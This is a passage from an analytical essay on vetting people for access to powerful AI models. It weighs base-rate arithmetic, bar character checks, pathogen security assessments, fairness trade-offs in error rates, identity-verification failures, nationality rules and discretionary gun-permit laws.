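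How often a check is right about the people it flags depends heavily on the share of applicants who are malicious, which no gatekeeper knows. If 1 applicant in 100 were malicious, roughly one in six or seven of the people flagged by the same check would be malicious. A stronger model might attract a larger share of malicious applicants, so a check that was nearly useless for one release could be more useful for the next.

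The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives a similar example from an earlier study of polygraphs (lie detectors). An employer tests 10,000 people, including 10 spies. If it sets the test to catch most spies, about 1,606 people fail, of whom 8 are spies. If it sets the test to spare loyal employees, only about 40 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly. Trusting everyone without a test would classify about 99.9% correctly, so high overall accuracy is little evidence that a check catches anyone.

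### Second looks and high stakes

A false alarm does less damage if it only leads to a closer look. Suppose that reviewers examine the 5,009 or so flagged applicants and are as accurate as the first check. They would refuse about 8 attackers and 250 harmless people, so about 1 refusal in 32 would be correct. About two attackers would get in, one missed by the first check and one wrongly cleared by the reviewers. At two hours a case, the reviews would keep five or six people busy for a year.

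This improvement depends on fresh evidence. Reviewers who reread the same credit report and old conviction will tend to repeat the first check's mistakes. They would learn more by asking a system's owner whether they had authorised the applicant's test. Even a useful review takes time, which a defender in the middle of an intrusion may not have.

If the gatekeeper instead refuses everyone it flags, it turns away about 555 applicants who would have done no harm for every attacker it keeps out. The policy is worthwhile only if preventing one misuse is worth more than the total cost of those false refusals. If each costs $2,000, counting the applicant's lost work and the flaws that stay unrepaired, each attacker would have to do more than about $1.1 million of damage to justify the policy. That is possible, since the BlackCat conspirators took slightly more than that from a single victim. But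 a refusal prevents the damage only if the attacker can't use another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If half of the refused attackers could do so, the threshold would double.

LaFollette's sliding standard might allow thousands of false refusals for help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic, because the possible harm is so large. It would hardly allow that many for routine malware analysis. Even when refusal is justified overall, each person the check flags has about a 99.8% chance of being harmless, so a gatekeeper should not tell a client or another AI company that the person is untrustworthy.

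### What the bar's questions predicted

Some of the best evidence on real character checks comes from the licensing of lawyers. By 1928 nearly every American state required applicants to the bar, the licensed legal profession, to show good character. A widely used form is now 36 pages long and covers topics such as jobs, debts and criminal history. A committee may then interview applicants whose answers raise concerns.

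Rhode examined this system in *Moral Character as a Professional Credential* (1985) and concluded that the profession had neither a coherent idea of character nor an effective way to predict it. *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* (Levin, 2023) recounts the main findings. In 41% of jurisdictions, examiners had rejected nobody on character grounds, and the overall rejection rate was about 0.2%. Most examiners told Rhode that employers' comments rarely or never helped them. References were little better, because almost every applicant could find someone to write one. A small security firm that gives Anthropic a client reference will likewise choose a satisfied client.

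Rhode also thought the inquiry came both too early and too late. Applicants had not yet faced the temptations of legal practice, but they had already spent years and a lot of money on law school, which made committees reluctant to refuse them. AI companies avoid the second problem, since a refused applicant has usually lost little more than the time spent applying.

In *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), Levin, Zozula and Siegelman tested whether lawyers' bar applications predicted later discipline. Among lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992, they compared the applications of 145 who had been disciplined by 2009 with those of 1,198 who had not. Of the disciplined lawyers, 23.8% had reported delinquent credit accounts, compared with 7.2% of the others, and 5.6% had reported a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1%.

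These differences did little to identify future offenders. After adjustment for other factors, a conviction had no statistically significant effect. Delinquent credit raised the chance of discipline by 2.7 percentage points and being male raised it by 2.5, so a committee that refused people for bad credit would have almost as good a reason to refuse men. The researchers then built a statistical model from all the application data and predicted discipline for anyone whose estimated chance of it was above 50%. The model raised no false alarms, but it identified only 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers.

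A lower threshold would have caught more future offenders but also raised more false alarms. The authorities disciplined about 2.4% of lawyers admitted in those years. At that rate, 10,000 applicants would include 240 future offenders. Refusing everyone with delinquent credit would keep out about 57 of them, along with about 700 people who would never face discipline. Serious misuse of an AI model is probably much rarer than professional misconduct by lawyers, which would raise the proportion of false alarms.

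The Connecticut data have gaps. Applicants may have hidden things, since none disclosed discipline for academic cheating and only about 1% reported dependence on alcohol or drugs. Disciplinary authorities also miss a lot of misconduct, such as overbilling. The study couldn't include people who never applied because they expected to fail, some of whom might have become dishonest lawyers. Committees refused only about 0.14% of applicants, so the absence of those people from the data can hardly explain the result.

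Even the weak associations may have little to do with character. Lawyers from less wealthy families are more likely to have debts, attend lower-ranked schools and work in small practices with little office support. Lawyers in such practices face discipline more often, sometimes for failing to return a client's calls. The grievances that led to discipline came an average of 10.7 years after admission, long enough for a lawyer's career to shape their conduct. An AI company that relied on credit checks might similarly learn more about applicants' income than about their honesty.

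An earlier Minnesota study had seemed more favourable to character checks, finding that applicants who disclosed a troubled history were four times as likely to commit professional misconduct. But it covered only 52 disciplined lawyers, and one of its authors later said that it "was not conducted scientifically".

Observed conduct in the relevant work seems to be a better guide. One medical study that Levin describes compared 235 disciplined doctors with others from the same medical schools, and found a strong association between discipline and unprofessional behaviour recorded by supervisors during training. In another, residents (doctors in specialist training) with poor ratings for professionalism or low certification scores were nearly twice as likely as usual to be disciplined later, though most of them were not. For AI access, the closest equivalent would be how someone had behaved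 with a less powerful tier, but an attacker who knew this could behave well until they were given more access.

### Politics as evidence of bad character

A vague standard also lets examiners treat unpopular opinions as character defects. Character requirements for American lawyers became stricter in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly because established lawyers wanted to keep out immigrants. Rhode lists "women, minorities, adulterers, radicals, and bankrupts" among the people excluded over the years.

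In the 1950s, bar examiners used character checks against communists. New Mexico's examiners refused to let Rudolph Schware sit the bar exam, citing false names he had used in the 1930s, arrests that never led to a conviction, and his membership of the Communist Party, which he had left in 1940. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court held that this evidence did not reasonably support a finding of bad character, because party membership alone did not show that he had done anything wrong and the arrests and false names were many years old. It also ruled that any requirement for joining the bar must have a rational connection with fitness to practise law.

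In California, Raphael Konigsberg presented testimonials to his character but refused to answer questions about his politics, and the state's bar examiners turned him down. The Supreme Court overturned their decision in 1957, warning that a requirement as vague as "good moral character" could be used to reject applicants in arbitrary and discriminatory ways. The examiners then asked him again whether he had been a Communist, and he again declined to answer. In 1961 the Court upheld his exclusion by five votes to four, on the ground that he had obstructed their inquiry. An applicant could therefore be excluded for refusing to answer a political question even if the honest answer would not have justified excluding him.

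Examiners still sometimes take resistance as evidence of bad character. Levin's 2023 essay describes an Ohio applicant who refused to detail every traffic violation from the previous ten years and added provocative remarks about the request. He gave his licence number and his record for the past three years, but Ohio denied him admission. Security researchers often dislike intrusive questions, and many defend privacy on principle. A gatekeeper that treated reluctance as suspicious would refuse some of these people but would not flag a patient criminal who answered every question politely.

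*Schware* supplies a useful rule for AI vetting, which is that a gatekeeper should be able to explain how each fact it relies on is relevant to misuse of the capability. Taking part in a violent attack on a laboratory would be relevant, but signing a petition against animal testing or criticising an AI company would not. Membership of an organisation is harder to judge when it includes both lawful campaigners and people who commit crimes. A gatekeeper could ask what the applicant did there and ignore the membership itself.

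### Access to dangerous pathogens

The closest existing parallel to vetting for AI biology tools is the control of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law treats as especially dangerous. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress required anyone with unescorted access to these materials to pass a security risk assessment. Applicants supply fingerprints and answer questions about matters such as crime and drug use, and the FBI searches federal databases. The law automatically bars several groups, including people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. It also bars anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of certain terrorist links, even without a conviction.

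Much of this assessment checks applicants against a list instead of judging their character. This makes decisions more predictable but ignores circumstances. When the National Research Council examined the system in 2009, the age of an offence did not matter, and appeals could correct only factual errors. By then the programme had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or about 0.6%. Applicants appealed 58 rejections and won 22, so factual mistakes seem to have caused at least a tenth of rejections.

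NSABB took the low rejection rate as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the assessment deterred them from applying. The National Research Council was rightly more cautious. It saw no basis for judging whether the screening was effective or too lax without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The rate would also be low if almost nobody wanted to misuse a pathogen, or if the databases contained no trace of those who did.

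Both bodies considered adding more personal checks. Some federal laboratories already used personnel reliability programmes, which could include psychological tests, credit checks, polygraphs and interviews with referees. NSABB found little evidence that these measures identified people likely to misuse their access. Psychological tests could often detect major mental illness, but detecting malicious intent seemed extremely difficult, if not impossible. The board called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for this workforce because graduate students and professors are at very different stages of their financial lives.

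Character checks can also fail because motives can change, as research on spies shows. The National Research Council cites an analysis of about 170 Americans who committed espionage. Money was the only motive for 74% of those who began in the 1980s, but for only one person among those who began after 1990. Screeners who based a financial check on the earlier cases would have looked for the wrong thing. Mental illness is also a poor general warning sign, since research has found it no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the wider population.

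The council found better evidence for integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past behaviour and can predict theft or absenteeism at work. But no research had linked their results to the kinds of betrayal that matter in national security, and someone who steals from an employer may have no wish to help a terrorist. In 2023 Levin still described integrity tests as having only modest value, citing among other work a 2022 study of serious misconduct by police officers. Levin also found no evidence that bar examiners had become better at predicting who would cause trouble.

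### The case of Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* reports that the FBI eventually concluded the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could indict him, so the case never went to trial. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that an independent review later found the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt. His case therefore can't show with certainty that vetting let an attacker through.

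A court-authorised panel of experts studied Ivins's psychiatric records and concluded that the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented. CBS News' *Panel* explains that Ivins had left his long psychiatric history off the laboratory's annual medical forms, and that background investigators had not followed up the clues he did give. The investigators could have obtained his records, because he had signed several waivers of medical privacy.

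Warning signs are easy to recognise after an attack. The panel studied one man whom investigators already believed guilty, so its findings can't show how many harmless scientists have similar histories. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed that bioterrorists fit a profile. Excluding everyone with a psychiatric history would wrongly refuse many people and might discourage scientists from seeking treatment. The assessment Congress introduced after the attacks does not exclude people simply for having had voluntary treatment, so it might not have excluded Ivins.

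The case more strongly supports the more modest practice of checking whether people's statements are true. In research on police recruits, officers who later faced discipline differed from the others in how often they had omitted or contradicted facts about their past when they applied. An omission can be innocent, but a gatekeeper can ask about it without needing to assess the applicant's character.

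NSABB decided against a compulsory national reliability programme. It recommended a stronger culture of responsibility, in which laboratory leaders know their staff and colleagues report worrying behaviour. The National Research Council reached a similar view because most attackers in the cases it reviewed had given some sign beforehand. Neither body had measured whether such a culture reduces misuse. NSABB relied largely on what people told it in consultations, and the National Research Council's review started from attackers, so it has the same weakness as the Ivins panel. NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to have a temporary personal cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. Colleagues who notice it can at least offer help, which is more useful in most false alarms than refusing access.

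### What weak checks still achieve

Defenders of character checks can accept that the checks predict poorly and still want to keep them. A malicious person may decide not to apply, or may confess to something because they expect an investigator to find it anyway. The National Research Council acknowledges that polygraphs may have both effects even if they can't detect lies, and suggests that this may be why some agencies still use them. A check also creates a record that investigators can use later. An attacker who needs a false identity, a plausible employer and a referee has more to pay for and more chances to make a mistake.

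These benefits come from accountability, meaning that the gatekeeper can find users and hold them to what they said. A gatekeeper that made no judgement of character could provide the same benefits. Suppose it confirmed each applicant's identity and employer, had them sign a statement of what they would do, and admitted everyone whose answers were true. Its records would be just as good, a false identity would be just as hard to obtain, and people who feared that investigators would trace an attack to them would have the same reason to stay away.

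The fear of rejection would mostly disappear if applicants knew how limited the check was, so it is a fragile deterrent. A report on New York's bar committees in the 1970s quoted a member who worried that publishing figures on how rarely the committee rejected anyone would "ruin the mystique of the committee". A determined criminal may realize that the check is weak, while an honest person with an old conviction may overestimate it and never apply.

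Judging people's character can weaken accountability by giving them a reason to hide things. Abby Padlock applied to join the Wisconsin bar after a conviction for transporting marijuana. At a hearing, she answered a question by disclosing an earlier, unprosecuted drug deal, and the examiners counted it against her. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reversed their decision in 2021, partly because expecting applicants to volunteer such facts would put candid ones at a disadvantage. An AI company that wants its users to report their own mistakes has a similar reason not to treat every admission as a sign of bad character.

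A weak check can also create false confidence. The National Research Council cites a warning from industrial psychologists that a company might introduce an integrity test, switch off its security cameras and then suffer more theft. An AI company that cut back its monitoring of approved users because they had passed a background check would make the same mistake.

Accountability did not stop the BlackCat conspirators, and an attacker abroad who uses a stolen identity may be beyond the reach of any court. Refusing applicants because of past conduct can therefore sometimes be justified, particularly when the conduct was serious, recent and similar to the misuse the gatekeeper fears. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 applicants in the earlier example had been caught using ransomware, and one of them was among the ten attackers. Refusing all 50 would cause 49 false refusals instead of about 5,000, but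 the other nine attackers would still get in.

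## Fairness between groups

If a vetting scheme wrongly refuses 5,000 harmless people and those refusals are concentrated in one group, that group's members can reasonably complain, even if nobody intended that outcome. This complaint comes from people who fail a test, unlike the demographic objection to epistocracy, which was about the biases of people who pass.

People who call a test fair may mean any of four things:

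1. Same rule for all: everyone faces the same requirements, and the gatekeeper applies them in the same way.
2. Relevance: each requirement has something to do with the danger.
3. Similar pass rates: about the same share of each group gets in.
4. Similar error rates: harmless applicants are equally likely to be refused whichever group they belong to, and dangerous applicants are equally likely to get in.

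A test can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. A strength test for firefighters may be relevant to the job and still pass far fewer women than men. A lottery would give every group the same pass rate, but the result would have nothing to do with how dangerous anyone is. Louisiana's understanding clause was unfair in all four senses. If an honest registrar had asked everyone the same question about sewerage bonds, the test would have applied the same rule to everyone but still been unfair in the other three senses.

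### Griggs v. Duke Power

In American employment law, a test's relevance to the job matters when groups pass it at different rates. This principle comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), a Supreme Court case about an electricity company that had long kept certain jobs for white employees. As the Court described the dispute, the company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for those jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well, and both disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones. The company had introduced a written test on the day that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination, took effect.

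The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices ruled unanimously for the Black employees. They held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group and are unrelated to the job. They compared such requirements to the fable in which a fox and a stork are offered milk in a vessel that only one of them can drink from.

Under *Griggs*, an employer could keep a test with adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower pass rate for one group than for another, if it showed that the test was related to the job. Congress wrote a version of this rule into Title VII in 1991. The person complaining must first show that a particular practice causes adverse impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that shows this can still lose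 if it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less adverse impact.

The same steps suit vetting AI users. If a requirement for paid certificates excluded most applicants from poor countries, the gatekeeper should have to show that certificate holders cause fewer accidents than other approved users. To do that, it would need to keep accident records for both groups. If a free exercise on a practice network predicted accidents equally well, the gatekeeper would have no good reason to insist on the certificate.

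### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the federal agencies responsible for employment discrimination adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These include a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference in pass rates is large enough to need an explanation. If a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. For a test that 60% of one group and 42% of another pass, the calculation is:

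42 / 60 = 0.70

Since 0.70 is below 0.80, the employer would have to justify the test. A pass rate of at least 48% in the less successful group would have avoided this.

The rule can mislead when few people apply. If three of five applicants from one group pass and two of five from another do, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.67, but one person's result accounts for the difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a difference of 600 passes to 420 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

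It can also miss large differences in refusal rates when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, yet members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused. A gatekeeper that expects to admit most applicants should compare refusal rates as well.

### The law since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". This liability is legal responsibility for unequal effects without proof of intent. The order also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose it.

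The Justice Department went further in June 2026 with an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion holds that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race, and that unequal effects should count only where they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It presumes that background checks and aptitude tests are related to the job. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

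Other agencies have retreated too. The Education Department dropped its own standard in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on criminal background checks, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

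None of this repeals the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises a reply by the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, who say the opinion binds nobody outside the executive branch. A rejected job applicant can still sue, but should not expect much help from the federal government. The Supreme Court may also narrow the law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII.

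The opinion's best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have been unlawful. Kim and Johnson answer that the opinion has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Still, the case shows the risk of adjusting a test after seeing who passed. A gatekeeper can better defend its test if it checks the relevance of each requirement before anyone applies and rejects any certificate that predicts nothing, regardless of who would fail it.

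Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, so it mostly doesn't govern a company's choice of customers. But it may affect AI vetting indirectly. Anthropic requires organisations to attest to background checks for Red Team Access, and an employer that keeps someone off the team because of an old conviction may be making an employment decision covered by Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume the check is relevant, although the Connecticut study of lawyers gives that presumption little support.

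### Why error rates cannot all be equal

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high-risk far more often than white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true, because the measured rate of reoffending differed between the groups.

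Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the arithmetic behind this. For a check on AI applicants, it uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of applicants who would misuse access.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those misusers whom the check refuses.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would in fact have misused access.
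- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless applicants whom the check refuses. It is the rate of false refusals.

They are related by this formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. The check refuses misusers who make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless people on average. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is harmless but refused. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the harmless share of the group, gives the false refusal rate.

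Suppose the base rate is 1% in group A and 2% in group B, and the check has a PPV of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8 in both. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would misuse access | 100 | 200 |
| Misusers refused | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless people refused | 320 | 640 |
| All harmless people | 9,900 | 9,800 |
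| False refusal rate | 3.2% | 6.5% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the check catches the same share of misusers in each. But a harmless member of group B is twice as likely to be refused as a harmless member of group A, because more of the other members of group B would misuse the capabilities.

The gatekeeper can remove that difference only by creating another. If it lowers group B's false refusal rate to 3.2% and still catches 80% of misusers, about 34% of its refusals in group B will be correct, compared with 20% in group A. It would then require stronger evidence to refuse someone from group B. If it instead keeps that share at 20% in both groups, with the same false refusal rate, it will catch only about 79 of group B's 200 misusers and admit 121, compared with 40 under the original check.

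*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for checks that give each person a score. It considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of misuse in every group, the average score among misusers should be the same in every group, and the average score among harmless people should also be the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have the same rate of misuse or the score predicts misuse perfectly.

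Better evidence makes the conflict less serious but does not remove it. If half of all refusals were correct, the false refusal rates in the example would fall to 0.8% and 1.6%. Group B's rate would still be double Group A's, but the gap would shrink from about 3.3 percentage points to 0.8.

A gatekeeper must therefore choose which kind of equality matters most. Northpointe's kind has some appeal, since it seems right that equally strong evidence should lead to the same decision about anyone. It is most convincing when the evidence is something the applicant did, such as running ransomware, and much less so when the evidence is a debt or an address, which may partly stand in for group membership. For checks of the latter kind, an equal rate of false refusals across groups seems the better aim, because harmless applicants can't control their group's base rate.

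Differences in false refusal rates between groups are also easier to measure in AI vetting than in criminal justice, because serious misuse is probably so rare that almost everyone a character check refuses is harmless. In the earlier example with 10 attackers among 100,000 applicants, the check flagged 5.009% of all applicants and 5% of the harmless ones. A gatekeeper can therefore closely estimate the difference in false refusals by comparing each group's overall refusal rate, even without ever learning who was malicious. This method doesn't work for competence tests, because unskilled applicants who would cause accidents may be common. A gatekeeper also can't compare how well the character check catches attackers in each group, because ten attackers are far too few to divide into groups.

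### Five criteria compared

The table applies the four meanings of fairness to requirements that AI companies use or might use. The last two columns are reasoned guesses, except for the failure rates of photo ID checks, which researchers have measured.

| Criterion | Same rule for all? | Relevance to the danger | Who passes less often | Typical false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid certificate | Yes | Some for accidents, little for misuse | People for whom the fee is a large expense | A skilled tester who can't afford the exam |
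| Established employer | Yes | Some, since an employer can supervise staff | Freelancers, newcomers, groups the industry has seldom hired | A volunteer who maintains widely used code |
| Registered company | Yes | Weak, though it gives investigators someone to find | People in places where registering is slow or expensive | An informal group of researchers |
| Government photo ID | Yes, if the software works equally well for everyone | Good for tracing users, none for their intentions | People with no current document or whom the software misreads | An honest person whose selfie fails |
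| Country of residence | One list applies to everyone, but it treats people differently by place | Some for pressure from governments, little for personal honesty | Everyone in an excluded country | Almost every applicant from that country |

Requiring the same paid certificate of everyone does little by itself to make access fair. A bank may pay for its testers' exams from a training budget, while a freelancer in Nairobi may have to save for months to take the same exam. Anthropic reduces this problem by accepting other evidence from established firms, though earning credit for reporting a flaw also takes time and equipment.

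Requiring people to work for certain employers can perpetuate past exclusions. If security firms in some country have mostly hired men from a few universities, a rule that admits only those firms' employees will mostly admit men from those universities. This resembles Duke Power's diploma rule, which depended on schooling that the state had provided unequally.

Small disadvantages also accumulate. Suppose a programme has five requirements, and 90% of one group and 80% of another meet each one. The ratio of pass rates for each requirement is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the results are independent, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second meet all five, a ratio of 0.55. Under the June 2026 opinion, a plaintiff must identify the specific practice behind a disparity. An audit that likewise examined each requirement separately would find nothing wrong with any of the five.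 A gatekeeper should therefore compare the groups' pass rates for the whole process as well as for each requirement.

### How often identity checks fail

Identity checks can wrongly refuse large numbers of people, even though they seem the least controversial requirement because they involve no judgement of character or skill. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products with the US General Services Administration. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used a phone to photograph their identity card and their own face, once for each product, in random order. The products checked the document, compared the two faces and tried to confirm that the selfie came from a live person.

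The researchers gave the products code names and measured how often each refused a genuine user. They called a product inequitable if any group's refusal rate fell outside a margin of error around the product's average.

| Product | Genuine users refused | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
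| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black users and users with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo refused more than 21% of genuine Black users. Hedgehog refused over half of its genuine users without a clear difference between groups, so a check can have equal error rates and still be very bad. The wide ranges also make findings of equity less reassuring. Badger refused 14% of users overall, but could have refused 22% of one group and still have counted as equitable. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to the upper limit for users with darker skin.

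The true failure rates may have been higher, because Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway. Products may also have improved since 2024. The published results do not cover how well each product caught fraud, so a low refusal rate could partly reflect a lax check.

Even the best result, a 10.5% failure rate, is high for a gatekeeper that requires a selfie from everyone. About 10,500 of 100,000 honest applicants would fail, roughly twice as many as the character check in the earlier example wrongly flagged. A second attempt would reduce this to about 1,100 if failures were pure chance, but a worn card or a poor camera will often fail again. Honest applicants who fail need another route, such as a check against official licence records or a meeting in person. Without one, a product like Dingo would exclude Black security researchers more often than others before anyone reviewed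 their work.

### Judging applicants by nationality

Nationality is the hardest of these criteria because a serious security argument supports it. Anthropic's October 2026 criteria reflected this argument, which is that a government may compel even an honest user to share access or findings. The argument does not depend on people from some countries being less honest. Suppose a country's law requires researchers to report software flaws to its intelligence service before they tell the vendor. An honest researcher there who uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a popular browser must either break the law or give the government time to use the flaw against dissidents abroad.

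References, certificates and a clean record don't reduce this risk, because it doesn't come from the researcher's character. The gatekeeper can't rely on courts to enforce its terms, since the government that broke them controls the courts. A state that gets hold of one account may have hundreds of skilled staff ready to use what it produces.

A weaker argument treats nationality as statistical evidence about individuals. Even if applicants from one country were twice as likely as others to misuse access, almost all of them would still be harmless, so refusing them all would be very crude. The argument from compulsion doesn't assume that applicants from different countries differ in honesty, but it also has limits. To compel someone, a government has to learn that they have access and decide to use them, and it may find it easier to steal an account or set up a company abroad. A nationality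 rule also doesn't stop criminals at home, such as the BlackCat conspirators.

The main objection to refusing people because of their citizenship is that nobody chooses where they are born, and few people can easily change their citizenship. The 2025 executive order objects to consigning citizens to a certain fate "based on their immutable characteristics". It was written about race and sex among Americans, but the principle is hard to limit to those cases. Applicants refused because of their citizenship can't improve their chances by studying, behaving well or waiting.

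It can be fair to refuse someone because of a trait they didn't choose. Countries can refuse to let blind people drive, for example, because blindness affects how a person drives. A nationality rule instead refuses people because of what someone else might force them to do. It treats people living under a coercive government as that government's agents, although they are its most likely victims and some of them have the most urgent need for defensive tools.

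Refusing applicants because a foreign government has power over them is more like quarantine than like driver licensing. Health officials may confine a traveller who has done nothing wrong because of where the traveller has been. Most people accept this if the exposure is real, the disease is serious and the confinement ends when the danger does. Officials also owe the traveller food and care, and should not treat them as guilty. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper that refuses applicants on this ground should review the rule when the foreign country's law changes, and should not describe them as untrustworthy.

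The comparison also suggests that citizenship is usually the wrong criterion. A citizenship rule might refuse an engineer who left Iran as a child and now works for a hospital in Toronto, but admit a Canadian who works for a state-owned company in a country with a disclosure law, although the Canadian is far more exposed to compulsion. Residence and the employer's legal position are better guides. They are imperfect because a government can threaten relatives who stayed behind, but that is a reason to examine individual cases rather than exclude every emigrant. The US rules on dangerous pathogens are cruder because they go by nationality.

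Even a rule based on residence produces extremely unequal errors. A gatekeeper that excludes a whole country refuses every harmless applicant there, while its other checks may refuse only a few in a hundred harmless applicants elsewhere. Only a very large possible harm can justify that difference. Helping a hospital engineer in such a country analyse a malware sample would give a hostile government almost nothing it lacks, and refusing would leave the hospital's patients exposed. But a gatekeeper could reasonably refuse the same engineer a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers used by millions, if it had found no way to keep the results from the government.

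## Published rules, reasons and appeals

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses a hospital engineer because the law where it believes the engineer lives could force them to hand over what they find. If the gatekeeper gives no reason, the engineer can't reply that they moved to Toronto last spring. Nobody else can check whether the gatekeeper applies the same objection to a large bank in the engineer's former city.

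A vetting scheme is auditable if an outsider can learn the rule, see how the gatekeeper applied it, and show when the gatekeeper applied it wrongly. Publishing the criteria lets people learn the rule but little else. Louisiana printed its understanding clause in the state constitution, yet most registrars gave the test orally and left no record to check. An appeal can correct a mistake in one case if the applicant suspects it, but it rarely reveals a pattern. A Black applicant who appealed after being asked about sewerage bonds would not have learned from their own file that white applicants were being asked about free speech.

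### Rules and discretion in gun permits

American states have used both fixed rules and official judgement to decide who may carry a gun in public. Reason's *State Reactions to the SCOTUS Ruling Against Discretionary Carry-Permit Laws* distinguishes "may issue" laws, which gave officials broad leeway to refuse a permit on subjective grounds, from "shall issue" laws, under which officials generally have to approve anyone who meets objective conditions. The Supreme Court counted six may-issue states in 2022, though others disputed the classification.

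The labels could mislead, because a state whose law allowed permits might issue hardly any. Donohue, Oktay and colleagues describe the state systems as a spectrum and mention that observers considered Hawaii effectively "no issue", even though its statute allowed permits.

New York required applicants for an unrestricted licence to carry a gun to show "proper cause". The Congressional Research Service's *The Second Amendment at the Supreme Court* describes two applicants who already had restricted licences for hunting and target shooting, one of whom could also carry a gun to and from work. Officials refused them unrestricted licences because they had only a general wish to defend themselves. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, holding that the Second Amendment protects carrying a gun for self-defence outside the home and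 that a state may not demand proof of a special need.

The Court treated shall-issue laws much more favourably. The gun-rights advocate Mark Smith, in *NYSRPA v. Bruen*, quotes the Court's view that these systems contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards", often including a background check or a safety course. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, objected to New York's "open-ended discretion" but wrote that the state could still require a licence if the requirements were objective. RAND's *State Gun Regulations Are a Messy Patchwork* (2022) notes that the majority needed their votes.

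The scope of this approval is still disputed. In *People v. Thompson* (2025), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the state's shall-issue system. *Second Amendment* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticises the court for building a broad exemption from a footnote in *Bruen* and a concurring opinion.

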